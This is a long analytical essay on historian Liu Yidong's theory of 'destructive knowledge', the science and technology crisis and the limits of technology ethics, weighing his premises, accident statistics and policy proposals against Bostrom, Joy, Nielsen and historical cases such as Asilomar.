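# Liu Yidong on destructive knowledge, the science and technology crisis and the failure of technology ethics

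## Who Liu Yidong is and what he means by destructive knowledge

Liu Yidong (刘益东, born 1961) is a historian of science at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. He also works on the philosophy of science, technology strategy, and the relations between technology and society. Since 1998 he has studied one problem: research keeps adding to knowledge that people could use for mass destruction, nobody can remove that knowledge once it exists, and ethics codes, laws and inspections do not reach everyone able to use it. In 1999 Liu named such knowledge "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识). He uses the term "science and technology crisis" (科技危机) for a situation in which this knowledge accumulates while the safeguards against its use fail.

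Liu developed this argument in Chinese, and translations of the key term vary. The English keywords of his 2020 article include "ruin-causing knowledge". A colleague writing in the same journal issue used "destructive knowledge", which reads more easily.

### The definition

Liu (2020) gives his current definition in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risk and the crisis of human security"). He defines destructive knowledge as core knowledge, meaning core principles and techniques, that people can use to make weapons of mass destruction or any other product or scheme that leads to catastrophe. His examples are nuclear fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA technology and gene editing. Fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus, and in a chain reaction the neutrons from one split nucleus split others. Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different sources, and gene editing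 alters a genome at a chosen point.

Liu classifies knowledge as destructive according to how much destruction its military or malicious use could cause, rather than sorting it into good and bad. The class therefore includes facts about nature, such as fission and chain reactions, and laboratory methods that biologists use every day for harmless ends, such as recombinant DNA and gene editing. A scientist can produce destructive knowledge without thinking about weapons, and the knowledge stays in the class even if nobody ever uses it to build a weapon.

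Liu considers it important that the definition covers principles as well as techniques. He argues that discoveries tend to lead to applications, and that societies have built the institution of research and development to make sure they do, so anyone who accepts limits on technology must also accept limits on science. This is his reply to the many people who accept forbidden zones in technology but not in science.

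The definition depends on the word "core", which Liu leaves vague. No atomic bomb works without metallurgy and conventional explosives, yet few people would class a metallurgy textbook with the physics of fission. To apply the definition, one would need to know how closely a piece of knowledge must be tied to the weapon and how large a disaster must be to count. The 2020 article sets neither threshold. For detail, Liu refers readers to a 2007 book in which he distinguishes narrow from broad and "hard" from "soft" destructive knowledge. The vagueness would do little harm if the term only described a danger, but Liu also wants compulsory worldwide rules for research, with licences and forbidden areas, and someone would have to decide which knowledge those rules cover. Including all recombinant DNA technology, for example, would bring a good part of modern biology under them.

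### Why he avoids the "double-edged sword"

People discussing these matters, in Chinese as in English, usually call technology a double-edged sword. Wang and Gao (2022), in *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神* ("The new spirit of ethical governance under new conditions of technological alienation"), trace the phrase to a basic and long-standing consensus among scholars that technology both helps and harms.

Liu thinks discussions that start from the phrase "double-edged sword" tend to stall, since one side can always cite a technology's benefits and the other its harms. The phrase also encourages what he considers a false hope, that society can promote the benefits and avoid the harms. For ordinary technology he accepts something like a balance. The internet saves people time when they search for information and wastes their time when they play games, and the two effects roughly cancel. He sees no such balance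 at the frontier, where the benefits of nuclear medicine do not make up for a nuclear war, and those of gene therapy do not make up for an engineered epidemic. Finally, treating technology as a neutral tool means relying entirely on the character of its users, and Liu thinks a few bad or careless users are enough to cause disaster.

Liu is right that the sword metaphor settles nothing, but it is doubtful that his new term settles more. A reader can agree that gene editing is destructive knowledge in Liu's sense and still want to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a large and certain gain. The claim that no gain could be large enough is a value judgment that does not follow from the definition. Benefits and harms are also less separate than Liu's examples suggest. Manufacturers use recombinant DNA technology to make the hepatitis B vaccine, so knowledge that could help someone engineer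 an epidemic already prevents deaths from a natural one. In that case the benefit and harm are of the same kind, so one can at least try to compare them.

### The thesis from 1999 to 2018

Liu's 2020 references include only one of his own works from 1999, an essay whose title is a question about whether the aim of science is the pursuit of truth. It appeared in a collection edited by Song Zhenghai. In 2000 Liu published "The greatest challenge facing humanity and the transformation of science" in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, a Chinese journal for the philosophy of science. He still cites this paper for the definition of destructive knowledge.

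In a 2002 paper in the same journal, the second part of an essay on how the growth of scientific knowledge has escaped control, Liu asks whether society can stop destructive knowledge from growing and spreading while knowledge in general grows. He now calls this the basic question of the subject, and it amounts to asking whether society can choose which knowledge to produce. Liu answers that it cannot under the present union of science and the market economy, and he gives 26 reasons.

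In his 2007 book, *The Intelligence Industry Revolution* (智业革命), Liu added a programme for change to his diagnosis. In the subtitle, he presents the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge as forcing science, industry and society to change. "Intelligence industry" is his name for the business of selling ideas and culture, which includes think tanks and creative work, and does not refer to artificial intelligence.

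Liu set out the economic side of the argument for general readers in *科技创新是美国实行市场经济的生命线* ("Technological innovation is the lifeline of the American market economy"), published in the magazine *China Strategic Emerging Industry* in April 2015. Liu starts from the fact that modern products last. A computer chip, for example, can run for seven or eight years. If customers replaced their devices only when they wore out, many technology companies would fail and their workers would lose their jobs, so the companies must keep bringing out new products. Liu argues that research and development produces patents fairly reliably, while other kinds of innovation, such as in organisation or service, come too irregularly for companies to depend on.

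Liu objects that all of this innovation is "extensive" (粗放式), a word Chinese economists use for growth that consumes resources heavily. In his account, companies count the profits of an innovation and leave its risks to others. He compares this to a village paper mill that grows rich by polluting the local river while its neighbours suffer the harm, and he describes the United States as such a mill on a global scale. Liu argues that extensive innovation makes destructive knowledge grow and spread, and that its spread multiplies destructive weapons and products, which feed terrorism, including terrorism by individuals acting alone. For the size of the danger, he relies on warnings by well-known figures, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he reports as putting the chance of human extinction this century at 20 percent or more. Such numbers are personal estimates and do not by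 themselves support Liu's causal argument.

The paper-mill comparison works well for pollution but less well for Liu's own examples of destructive knowledge. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission at a research institute in Berlin, a wartime government project achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and university laboratories developed both recombinant DNA technology and modern gene editing. Profit may well have sped up the spread of the biological methods, but it does not explain how any of the four originated. Liu's 2020 article gives a broader explanation that fits them better. It centres on competition, including the race among scientists to be first with a discovery and the race among states for better weapons.

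In the 2018 paper, Liu brings these strands together. Its title translates as "Destructive knowledge and the failure of technology ethics: the science and technology crisis and the intelligence industry revolution it sets off", and it appeared in that year's issue 6 of the social science journal of Shandong University of Science and Technology, on pages 1 to 15. Judging by the five points at which he cites it in his 2020 article, he argues that humanity's lines of defence against major technological risk have serious gaps. Ethics, law and safety supervision are essential, but in his view they have limits and holes. Under the present model of development, he argues, society can extend the benefits of technology but cannot, or can hardly, avoid the harms that come with them. He considers the risk unprecedented in its severity, complexity, urgency and probability, and in how hard it is to recognise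 and prevent. He sees part of the way out in a new industrial revolution led by think tanks, cultural and creative businesses and social enterprises.

The paper ends with industrial policy because it connects weapons knowledge to the economy through extensive innovation. If the way companies and countries compete makes destructive knowledge grow, and ethics cannot hold it back, then the economy itself has to change. Any weakness in this causal argument therefore also weakens the economic proposal.

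### The restatements of 2020 and 2024

Liu finished the 2020 article during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and it appeared that August in the *Journal of Engineering Studies*. He now uses the term "major technological risk" in the title, with destructive knowledge as the basic concept. He bases the theory on four premises, including that scientific knowledge cannot be undone, and lists ten gaps in humanity's defences.

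Liu credits Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, with excellent work on definitions and categories. But he objects that this literature puts asteroids and engineered viruses in one class, although natural and technological dangers differ in kind. A 2017 report from Bostrom's group named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as the most pressing risks and called for more international cooperation. Liu complains that it never examined the economic system behind the dangers or the gaps in the defences. He makes a similar complaint about Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist of the "risk society". Liu thinks Beck took climate change for the greatest risk and did not look beyond it.

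Liu disagrees most sharply with researchers on global catastrophic risk about probability. They commonly describe global catastrophes as unlikely but terrible. Liu calls this a platitude and says his own findings suggest the opposite, but he gives no figure, so readers cannot tell how far apart their views are.

Artificial intelligence has an uncertain place in Liu's account of destructive knowledge. His 2020 list of high-risk fields that should require a licence includes "strong" AI, synthetic biology and gene editing, but his four examples of destructive knowledge all come from physics and biology. *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* (Liu 2024), published in the journal *Philosophical Analysis*, focuses more on AI. It takes the surge in AI and the feeble response to it as signs that the science and technology crisis has carried humanity into a "high-risk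 society". "Bottom-line thinking" means planning for the worst case, which Liu wants to use to break the deadlock when people debate a danger endlessly without agreeing. "Reconsideration" is the philosopher Liu Dachun's term for an attitude of examining science without defending or attacking it.

The keywords of the 2024 paper include Liu's "bullet-train dilemma", the idea that society cannot stop to correct a large mistake and has to correct it while still moving. The term "destructive knowledge" appears in neither the keywords nor the abstract. This older term might fit AI badly. Fission rests on a compact principle, and anyone who knows that principle knows something about bombs. The danger from an AI system may lie more in a particular trained model, or in what its operators let it do, than in a principle that someone could write down.

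### Who has taken up the term

The clearest case is Liu Xiaoting, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University whose article directly follows Liu Yidong's in the same 2020 issue. In *风险本质与发展转型* ("The nature of risk and the transformation of development"), Liu Xiaoting (2020) urges scholars of major risk to replace the crude "double-edged sword" model with one built on destruction. He calls destructive knowledge the most crucial kind of risky technology, and credits Liu Yidong with showing that nobody can rule out major technological risk because such knowledge grows irreversibly. He names a book called *Destructive Knowledge* as his source, but his reference list has only *The Intelligence Industry Revolution*, which is probably the book he means.

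Liu Xiaoting adopts Liu Yidong's term more fully than his theory. His list of trends driving humanity into a dead end includes nuclear energy and weapons, pollution, global warming and the collapse of food chains, but only the nuclear entry involves destructive knowledge as Liu Yidong defines it. Liu Xiaoting also thinks that nuclear weapons have made another world war much less likely and have pushed the nuclear powers to work together against proliferation, even if an accident could still start a war. Liu Yidong, by contrast, attributes the absence of nuclear war to luck. Liu Yidong quotes Liu Xiaoting with approval in his own article, so Liu Xiaoting's use of the term shows a sympathetic colleague's support and is not an independent test of the thesis.

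Chinese philosophers of science also have a committee on technology risk governance and human security, within the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. According to the editors' note above Wang and Gao's article, the committee held a symposium on the ethical governance of major technological risks on 3 September 2022. This was one of a series of meetings that the society's branches held in response to guidelines on strengthening technology ethics, which the central offices of the Communist Party and the government had issued that March. The committee's name is very close to Liu's vocabulary, but the note does not mention him, and the similarity is weak evidence that he was involved. Wang and Gao discuss the threat of mass destruction through Marx's concept of alienation, without using Liu's term or citing him. They also propose ethical governance as the remedy, which Liu says cannot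 work in its present form.

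## The argument that danger accumulates, and the accident figures behind it

Liu argues from four general premises about frontier science, rather than from any one weapon or field. He concludes that a catastrophe grows more likely over time and must eventually happen unless the world changes how it does research. He cites counts of technological disasters and laboratory incidents to show that the trend has already begun.

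### The four premises

Liu sets out the premises in his 2020 article. One is that the benefits and harms of frontier technology do not cancel out. In his phrase, one bad effect hides a hundred good ones. Another is that societies cannot unlearn what they know, so the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would remain even if governments destroyed the weapons.

Another of Liu's premises is that discoveries tend to lead to applications. He thinks this tendency is strongest for the most destructive knowledge, because a state that leaves it unused fears attack by a state that uses it. Finally, he holds that research leads to more research without end. New knowledge meets old needs and creates new ones, and curiosity, the race for priority, competition and investors' money keep scientists from stopping at a sensible point. Liu quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that people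 find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, not because they are useful.

The premise about unlearning is the most secure. Written principles survive almost anything, although hands-on skill can vanish when an experienced team retires. The premise about application describes only a tendency, as nuclear weapons show. Physicists around the world have known about fission since 1939, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2018) attributes the small number of nuclear states partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

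The claim that benefits and harms do not cancel out concerns how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely one is. Xu, Qiao and Chen (2025), in *科技重大风险研究的范式问题与价值探究* ("The paradigm problem and value of research on major technological risk"), describe two quantitative definitions of risk. In the early 1980s Baruch Fischhoff and others defined it as the probability of an unwanted event. Early this century Martin Peterson and others defined it as a statistical expected value, which combines probability with severity. Liu's conclusion that catastrophe is inevitable depends only on probability, so he has to reach it from the other three premises.

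### From growing knowledge to inevitable catastrophe

Liu concludes from these premises that society cannot choose which knowledge to produce, the same answer he gave in 2002. In 2020 he repeats that he has 26 reasons for this conclusion but does not list them.

He does list six reasons for a closely related claim, that society cannot avoid the harms of technology while extending its benefits:

- People disagree about what counts as a harm. A military planner may see an atomic bomb as a benefit.
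- Some harms appear late, as those of the pesticide DDT did.
- Companies leave known harms in place to save money.
- Once a result is public, people will try every possible use of it.
- Competition forces people to adopt technologies they would rather avoid.
- Great destructive power tempts someone to use it.

Elsewhere in the article he adds that nobody can recognise dangerous research early enough to ban it.

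Liu concludes that since destructive knowledge grows and never shrinks, the danger accumulates, and past a certain level a catastrophe must follow. The probability of catastrophe keeps rising until then, unless people stop the process in time.

The argument is weakest where it infers a growing chance of disaster from a growing amount of knowledge. That chance also depends on how many people can use the knowledge, how many want to, what materials they need and how good the defences are. Any of these could change enough to offset the growth in knowledge.

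Liu could strengthen this step with a point that Bostrom makes in a footnote. When many people can each act independently, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches one as their number grows. If each person able to start an epidemic has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1 percent with 100 such people and about 63 percent with 10,000. Knowledge that spreads widely and needs no rare materials could therefore become dangerous quite suddenly. But this reasoning depends on the number of capable people, which does not have to rise with every discovery.

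### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows what would make catastrophe inevitable. The numbers below are illustrations and not Liu's. If no catastrophe has happened before a given year, the probability of getting through that year is one minus the chance of catastrophe in it. Multiplying these yearly probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole period.

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance over all time |
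|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 63% | Certain |
| Starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year | 18% | 18% |
| 1% in year one, half of that in year two, a third in year three, and so on | 5% | Certain |
| Starts at 0.1% and rises by 5% a year | 93% | Certain |

"Falls by 5% a year" means that each year's risk is 95 percent of the last. The yearly risks never add up to more than 20 percentage points, so humanity has a good chance of never suffering the catastrophe. In general, as long as no single year's risk reaches 100 percent, catastrophe is certain in the long run if and only if the yearly risks add up to infinity.

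All four of Liu's premises could be true even if the risk fell by 5 percent a year. Scientists would keep discovering destructive knowledge and nobody would forget any of it, but defences would improve faster than the threats. To reach his conclusion, Liu has to show that defences will not improve that fast. His list of ten gaps in humanity's defences is meant to show this, so his conclusion depends much more on the list than on the premises.

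The certainty of an eventual catastrophe also matters less than it seems. In the table's third case, catastrophe is certain, but its probability does not pass 50 percent for more than 10²⁹ years, far longer than the age of the universe. Practical decisions depend on the risk over the coming decades, and Liu gives no rate.

The same arithmetic helps assess his claim that the world has avoided nuclear war by luck. If the risk since 1945 had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 would have been about 44 percent. At 5 percent a year, it would have been under 2 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high yearly risk but almost none against a risk of 1 percent, which would still be alarming. Specialists disagree about the risk. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union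 had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always low.

### What the disaster count measures

As evidence of a rising trend, Liu reports about 6,152 technological disasters between 1900 and 2006, 92 percent of them in the last 30 years of that period. He takes the figures from a 2008 thesis by Liu Wen at the University of Science and Technology of China, who found that the number of disasters grew almost exponentially. That works out to roughly 190 disasters a year in the last three decades, compared with six or seven a year before.

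Part of this thirtyfold rise must be real, since the world of 1920 had few aircraft and chemical plants. But Liu Wen's data come from an emergency events database that Liu attributes to the World Health Organization. This is almost certainly EM-DAT, which a research centre in Belgium set up in 1988. Its compilers had to reconstruct earlier decades from surviving records, so they were far more likely to miss a ferry that sank in 1910 than a factory fire in 1995.

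The larger problem is that EM-DAT's technological disasters are mostly transport and industrial accidents, such as shipwrecks, explosions and collapsed buildings, and few of them involve destructive knowledge. A rise in shipwrecks is therefore very weak evidence about whether someone will release an engineered virus.

### What the laboratory count measures

The laboratory figures are closer to Liu's subject. Liu writes that leaks from biological laboratories in the United States rose from 16 in 2004 to 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. He attributes the numbers to a 2012 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They probably come from a 2012 study by Henkel, Miller and Weyant of reports that laboratories filed from 2004 to 2010. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the study's main finding in the title *Select-agent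 safety reports find little public health risk*.

"Leaks" is a misleading word for these incidents. US laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of a "select agent", a germ or toxin on a government list that had 72 entries in 2007. The National Select Agent Registry's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) defines a release to include occupational exposure, so an incident counts if a worker is exposed inside the laboratory, even if nothing escapes from the building. The reports also cover events other than releases. In one set of 74 that the CDC summarised, 46 concerned possible releases and two concerned late deliveries, one caused by a hurricane and the other by the holiday rush.

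Some incidents were still serious. Insurance Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) describes a worker in a laboratory coat and gloves who used tweezers to pick up broken glass contaminated with a virus that can inflame the brain, although the rules called for a laboratory where staff wear full pressure suits. It also reports that a shipment of plague bacteria bound for a US military institute went missing in 2003 and turned up in Belgium, where it was incinerated.

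Changes in reporting probably explain much of the increase. Katsnelson (2007), in *Biosafety accidents on the rise*, counted 36 reports by early October 2007, double the number for 2004, and noted that laboratories had failed to report some accidents, including several at Texas universities. According to the National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram*, regulators posted a guidance document on theft, loss and release in February 2008 and added more example scenarios in June 2010. Liu's two high counts come from those same two years. The dates are only circumstantial evidence, but it is hard to believe that laboratories became several times more dangerous between 2007 and 2008.

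Growth in the number of laboratories explains less of the rise. Liu says the number increased about twofold between 2004 and 2014. Even if he means that it tripled, and all of that growth came before 2010, 16 incidents would have become 48 at an unchanged rate per laboratory, well short of 269. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* gives the number registered with the select agent programme in 2010 as 1,495, or about one report for every five or six laboratories. Nobody can calculate a reliable long-term rate for all high-containment laboratories, because no federal agency was responsible for tracking their expansion. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found this in 2009, and it shared Liu's concern that the expansion itself carried risks.

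More reports can even be a sign of better safety, because a laboratory that hides its accidents gets no help preventing more. CIDRAP's *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents* quotes a CDC official as saying that the agency investigates potential releases with the laboratory and recommends ways to prevent a repeat.

Liu could rightly reply that every exposure is still a chance for something worse, but the size of that chance matters. Suppose laboratories have 269 incidents every year. There would be a pandemic about every four years if one incident in 1,000 started one, but only about every 370 years if one in 100,000 did. Liu does not estimate the share of incidents that would start a pandemic, and many select agents, including anthrax and the toxins, do not normally spread from person to person. The counts support his claim that containment sometimes fails, but not his claim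 that extinction is getting closer.

### Weak sources and dated forecasts

Liu chooses some of his sources poorly. He bases his account of US biological weapons research on an article by Larry Romanoff on Global Research, a Canadian website with a long record of publishing conspiracy theories. Romanoff claims that US agencies concentrated on pathogens aimed at particular ethnic groups, and that the Defense Department admitted to Congress that it ran about 130 biological weapons research facilities. Liu gives no title or date for the report to Congress, so readers cannot check whether those facilities worked on weapons or on protection against them. His argument would lose little without Romanoff, because the same passage cites better evidence, a 2019 newspaper report that US government bodies had approved controversial experiments to alter bird flu viruses.

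In his 2015 magazine article, Liu also cited predictions by well-known scientists and technologists, two of which can now be checked. Liu reports that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw a 50 percent chance of an event that would overturn civilisation within 20 years. If the 20 years began when Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in 2000, they ended in 2020 without such an event, though the Covid-19 pandemic came nearest. This is only weak evidence against Joy's forecast, because he gave even odds that no such event would happen.

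The other prediction comes from Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In Liu's version, a single act of bioterrorism or error in bioengineering before 2020 could quickly kill a million people. No outcome could refute this, because it only says what could happen. Rees himself went further and offered a bet that such an event would have killed a million people by 2020. No known bioterror attack killed anywhere near that many. Covid-19 did kill more than a million people by the end of that year, but Rees was right only if the virus came from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

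### Joy's and Bostrom's versions of the argument

In the same essay, Joy wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a year after Liu named destructive knowledge. Liu reports that Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because people could use them to make devastating weapons without scarce raw materials. Liu's broader term also covers nuclear fission, although a bomb still requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Liu's argument that danger accumulates is strongest for Joy's narrower class, where knowledge is most of what an attacker needs.

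Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is similar to Liu's thesis but more careful. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, which matches Liu's premise that knowledge cannot be unlearned. As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments would have no good way to keep the secret, and angry or deranged individuals would destroy many cities.

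Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over ten years.

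Liu sets no such threshold, and his claim is stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball at all, and if it doesn't, research can continue forever without devastating civilisation. Liu argues that the danger grows with the whole stock of destructive knowledge, and that catastrophe follows if nobody intervenes. Bostrom's version is easier to defend because he does not have to show that each addition to the stock raises the yearly risk.

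Liu criticises Bostrom for mixing natural with technological dangers and for ignoring both the gaps in humanity's defences and the economic system. These criticisms do not fit this paper well. Bostrom separates natural from technological vulnerabilities and builds his hypothesis around failures of policing and global governance. A working-paper version was available in 2018, but Liu's 2020 references do not include it. The criticism about the economy is stronger. Bostrom discusses incentives, such as a state's temptation to strike first, but he looks to policing and global governance for remedies, while Liu wants to replace the present form of economic competition.

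### Whether knowledge also protects

The main objection to Liu is that research produces defences as well as dangers. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* argues that scientific progress may be the source of the greatest risks humanity now faces, but that the coming century's breakthroughs will also provide powerful solutions. Bostrom adds that a vulnerability can end. If someone invented a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, the danger would last only until people had an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage from it. The order of discovery therefore matters even if people eventually invent everything, so he recommends speeding up protective technologies, such as better detection of disease outbreaks, and slowing down the most dangerous ones.

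Two of Liu's examples fit this objection. Project BioShield, for which the US government set aside 5.593 billion dollars from 2004 to 2013, mainly bought vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attack, but Liu presents it as an arms programme under a defensive name. He also cites the Swiss-led team that rebuilt the Covid-19 virus from synthetic DNA in 2020 as proof that a laboratory could make a virus able to harm the whole world. He is right, but the team developed the method so that scientists could study new viruses faster during an outbreak.

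The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes a position between Liu and the optimists. He asks whether people will discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks they probably will under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would lead to the discovery sooner. But he also thinks that how destructive a piece of knowledge is depends on the defences against it. A germ that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is immune, and a missile is less of a threat if its target already has a working shield. By this standard Liu's classification is incomplete, because the same knowledge can become more or less destructive over time.

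Nielsen acknowledges that this reply might fail if some recipes are so hard to defend against that the only protection is never to develop them. He thinks self-replicating machines might be an example. Bostrom warns that destruction may keep its advantage over protection however far technology advances. Dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann nevertheless thought that people had come through similar tests before and could do so again, through many small and timely decisions.

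Liu responds to this uncertainty by comparing what happens if each side is wrong. If the pessimists are wrong, Liu argues, the world only gets some technology a few decades late, which matters little in the long life of humanity, but if the optimists are wrong, it may lose its last chance to correct the mistake. This is a serious argument for delaying work that adds mainly to the danger, such as making a flu virus spread more easily. It is much weaker for biology as a whole, because without new vaccines for a few decades, many people would die in natural epidemics and the rest would be less protected against the biological weapons that others already know how to make.

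## Why he says technology ethics fails, tested on cases

The first gap on Liu's list is what he calls the failure of technology ethics (科技伦理失灵). He thinks safety requires binding every laboratory and every expert in the world, which ethics codes and laws cannot do. This could mean that ethics cannot guarantee safety, or that it does little to reduce risk. Liu's own cases and later events support the first claim and mostly count against the second.

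Liu does not openly say that ethics and law are useless. But to conclude that a catastrophe must come, he has to show more than that they cannot guarantee preventing one, because rules that kept lowering the yearly risk could hold it off indefinitely.

### Borders, defectors and overseers

Liu says ethics and law work well enough in ordinary life because the few people who break the rules do limited harm, but he thinks research is different. He counts 233 countries and territories, each with its own rules and loopholes, plus the high seas and desert islands, where monitoring is even harder. A scientist barred from doing an experiment in one country can do it in another. And a discovery only has to be made once, because the internet can then spread it.

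Better character among scientists will therefore not be enough. Even if most of them are conscientious, a few careless or malicious ones can cause a disaster, and Liu expects that the power advanced technology gives an individual will tempt somebody. He also doubts that companies will hold back a product that terrorists could easily adapt.

Liu next criticizes "responsible research and innovation", a European policy movement that asks researchers to consider the social effects of their work from the start. He objects that people disagree about what is responsible. For example, a nation that fears its enemy may consider a weapon project responsible even when it is deeply irresponsible towards humanity.

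He also thinks that overseers miss dangers created by people more able than themselves, a problem he calls "high-position blinding" (能力高位蒙蔽). His example is doping in sport, where the chemists who design drugs compete with the chemists who test for them. A partial remedy is to freeze athletes' samples and retest them years later with better methods, and many competitors at the 2012 London Olympics lost their medals this way. Such a delay is tolerable in sport, but detection years later would be of little use against an engineered virus.

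### What one defector in a thousand means

The argument about defectors is the strongest of these, and a calculation shows its force and its limits. Suppose a rule forbids an experiment, and each of 1,000 laboratories obeys it with a probability of 99.9 percent. The chance that all of them obey is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one disobeys is about 63 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of obedience and for a case in which only 20 laboratories can do the experiment. The figures are illustrative and are not Liu's.

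| Chance that each laboratory obeys | At least one breach among 1,000 | At least one breach among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 63% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 0.2% |

Liu is right that only perfect obedience would bring the risk to zero. But raising obedience from 99.9 to 99.99 percent cuts the chance of a breach among 1,000 laboratories from 63 to 10 percent. Ethics training, peer pressure and the fear of losing a grant could all help raise it. Liu's pessimism is more justified at low levels of obedience, where an improvement from 90 to 99 percent would hardly change the chance of a breach.

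These figures are based on the assumptions that the laboratories decide independently and are equally capable. Real laboratories copy and compete with one another, so their breaches would tend to cluster. In the extreme case where either all obey or none do, the chance of any breach falls to 0.1 percent, but a breach would involve all 1,000 laboratories. A breach also need not lead to disaster. If one in 100 did, the risk of disaster in the 63 percent case would be about 1 percent.

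Control of scarce materials or equipment reduces the number of laboratories that matter. Liu accepts that the need for plutonium or enriched uranium limits who can build a nuclear weapon, but he argues that biological, nanotechnological and AI weapons have no such bottleneck. In his 2015 magazine article, he pointed out that anyone could download the genetic sequence of smallpox or of the 1918 influenza virus. For most people the sequence was only a string of letters, but he expected DNA synthesisers to become good enough to turn such sequences into viruses.

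That example also shows that a control could be placed at the point of sale. Most people who want a long piece of DNA still have to order it from a company or buy a machine, and many companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. This screening does not depend on the customer's conscience, but it will protect less as home-made synthesis improves, or if some suppliers refuse to take part.

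### Control that comes too early or too late

Liu's remaining reason concerns time and starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Before a technology has taken shape and come into wide use, nobody can predict its consequences well. By the time the consequences are clear, so many people and industries depend on the technology that it is very hard to change.

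Xiao Leibo and Ke Wen (2012), in *技术评估中的科林格里奇困境* ("Collingridge's dilemma in technology assessment"), divide the problem into questions of time, knowledge and power. They argue that it rests on an old positivist picture of science, and that it disappears if we adopt the "technoscience" view developed in the 1980s, in which science, technology and society shape one another. Even if they are right about the philosophy, a regulator still has to decide this year about a product whose effects may appear in ten years. Collingridge's more practical advice was to choose technologies that people can easily correct later. That helps with a power station or a pesticide, but no one can correct a method for making a weapon once it has been published.

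Liu extends the dilemma to research itself and calls the result the forbidden-zone dilemma (科研禁区困境). He relies on a principle he takes from cognitive science, that people can reach new knowledge only from existing knowledge close to it. While there is plenty of time to ban a line of research, the neighbouring knowledge does not exist, so nobody can tell that the research is dangerous. Once that knowledge exists and the danger is plain, discoveries follow too quickly for a ban to work. Size causes a similar problem, because a small forbidden zone is easy to set up but does not stop the research, and one large enough to work is hard to set up.

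Liu's bullet-train dilemma (动车困境) is that society has to correct its mistakes while still moving. This matters most for large mistakes. Liu thinks correct understanding is enough to fix small ones, but to fix a large one, people must agree on the diagnosis, expect to gain from the change, act together effectively, and have various other conditions in their favour. He says environmental policy has met the first condition but not the second, and cites the American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He thinks the world has not even agreed on the diagnosis of technology's risks.

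Liu's 2015 article gives good examples of the momentum he has in mind. Genetically modified crops expanded about a hundredfold in little more than a decade of fierce controversy, and investment in nanotechnology kept rising despite warnings. These cases show that critics find it hard to stop a profitable technology. But neither technology has produced the kind of disaster Liu fears, so the cases are not evidence that stopping either one would have been right.

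There are also historical counterexamples. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which took agreement, shared interest and joint action. Biologists have even paused some of their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists generally complied until the Asilomar conference in California the following February, where they worked out safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Liu cites the historian Gao Lu, who compared Asilomar with the 2015 Washington summit on human gene editing and found that biotechnology had advanced rapidly in those 40 years while society's ability to adapt to it had barely improved. That is a fair criticism of progress since 1975, but the pause that began in 1974 did work.

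### Fission and the atomic bomb

Otto Hahn is Liu's main example of a responsible scientist whose work led to a weapon. In Berlin in December 1938, Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons. They were looking for elements close to uranium or heavier, and were baffled to find barium, which is much lighter. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. An ethics committee could not have stopped the experiment to prevent the discovery of fission, because nobody involved expected it.

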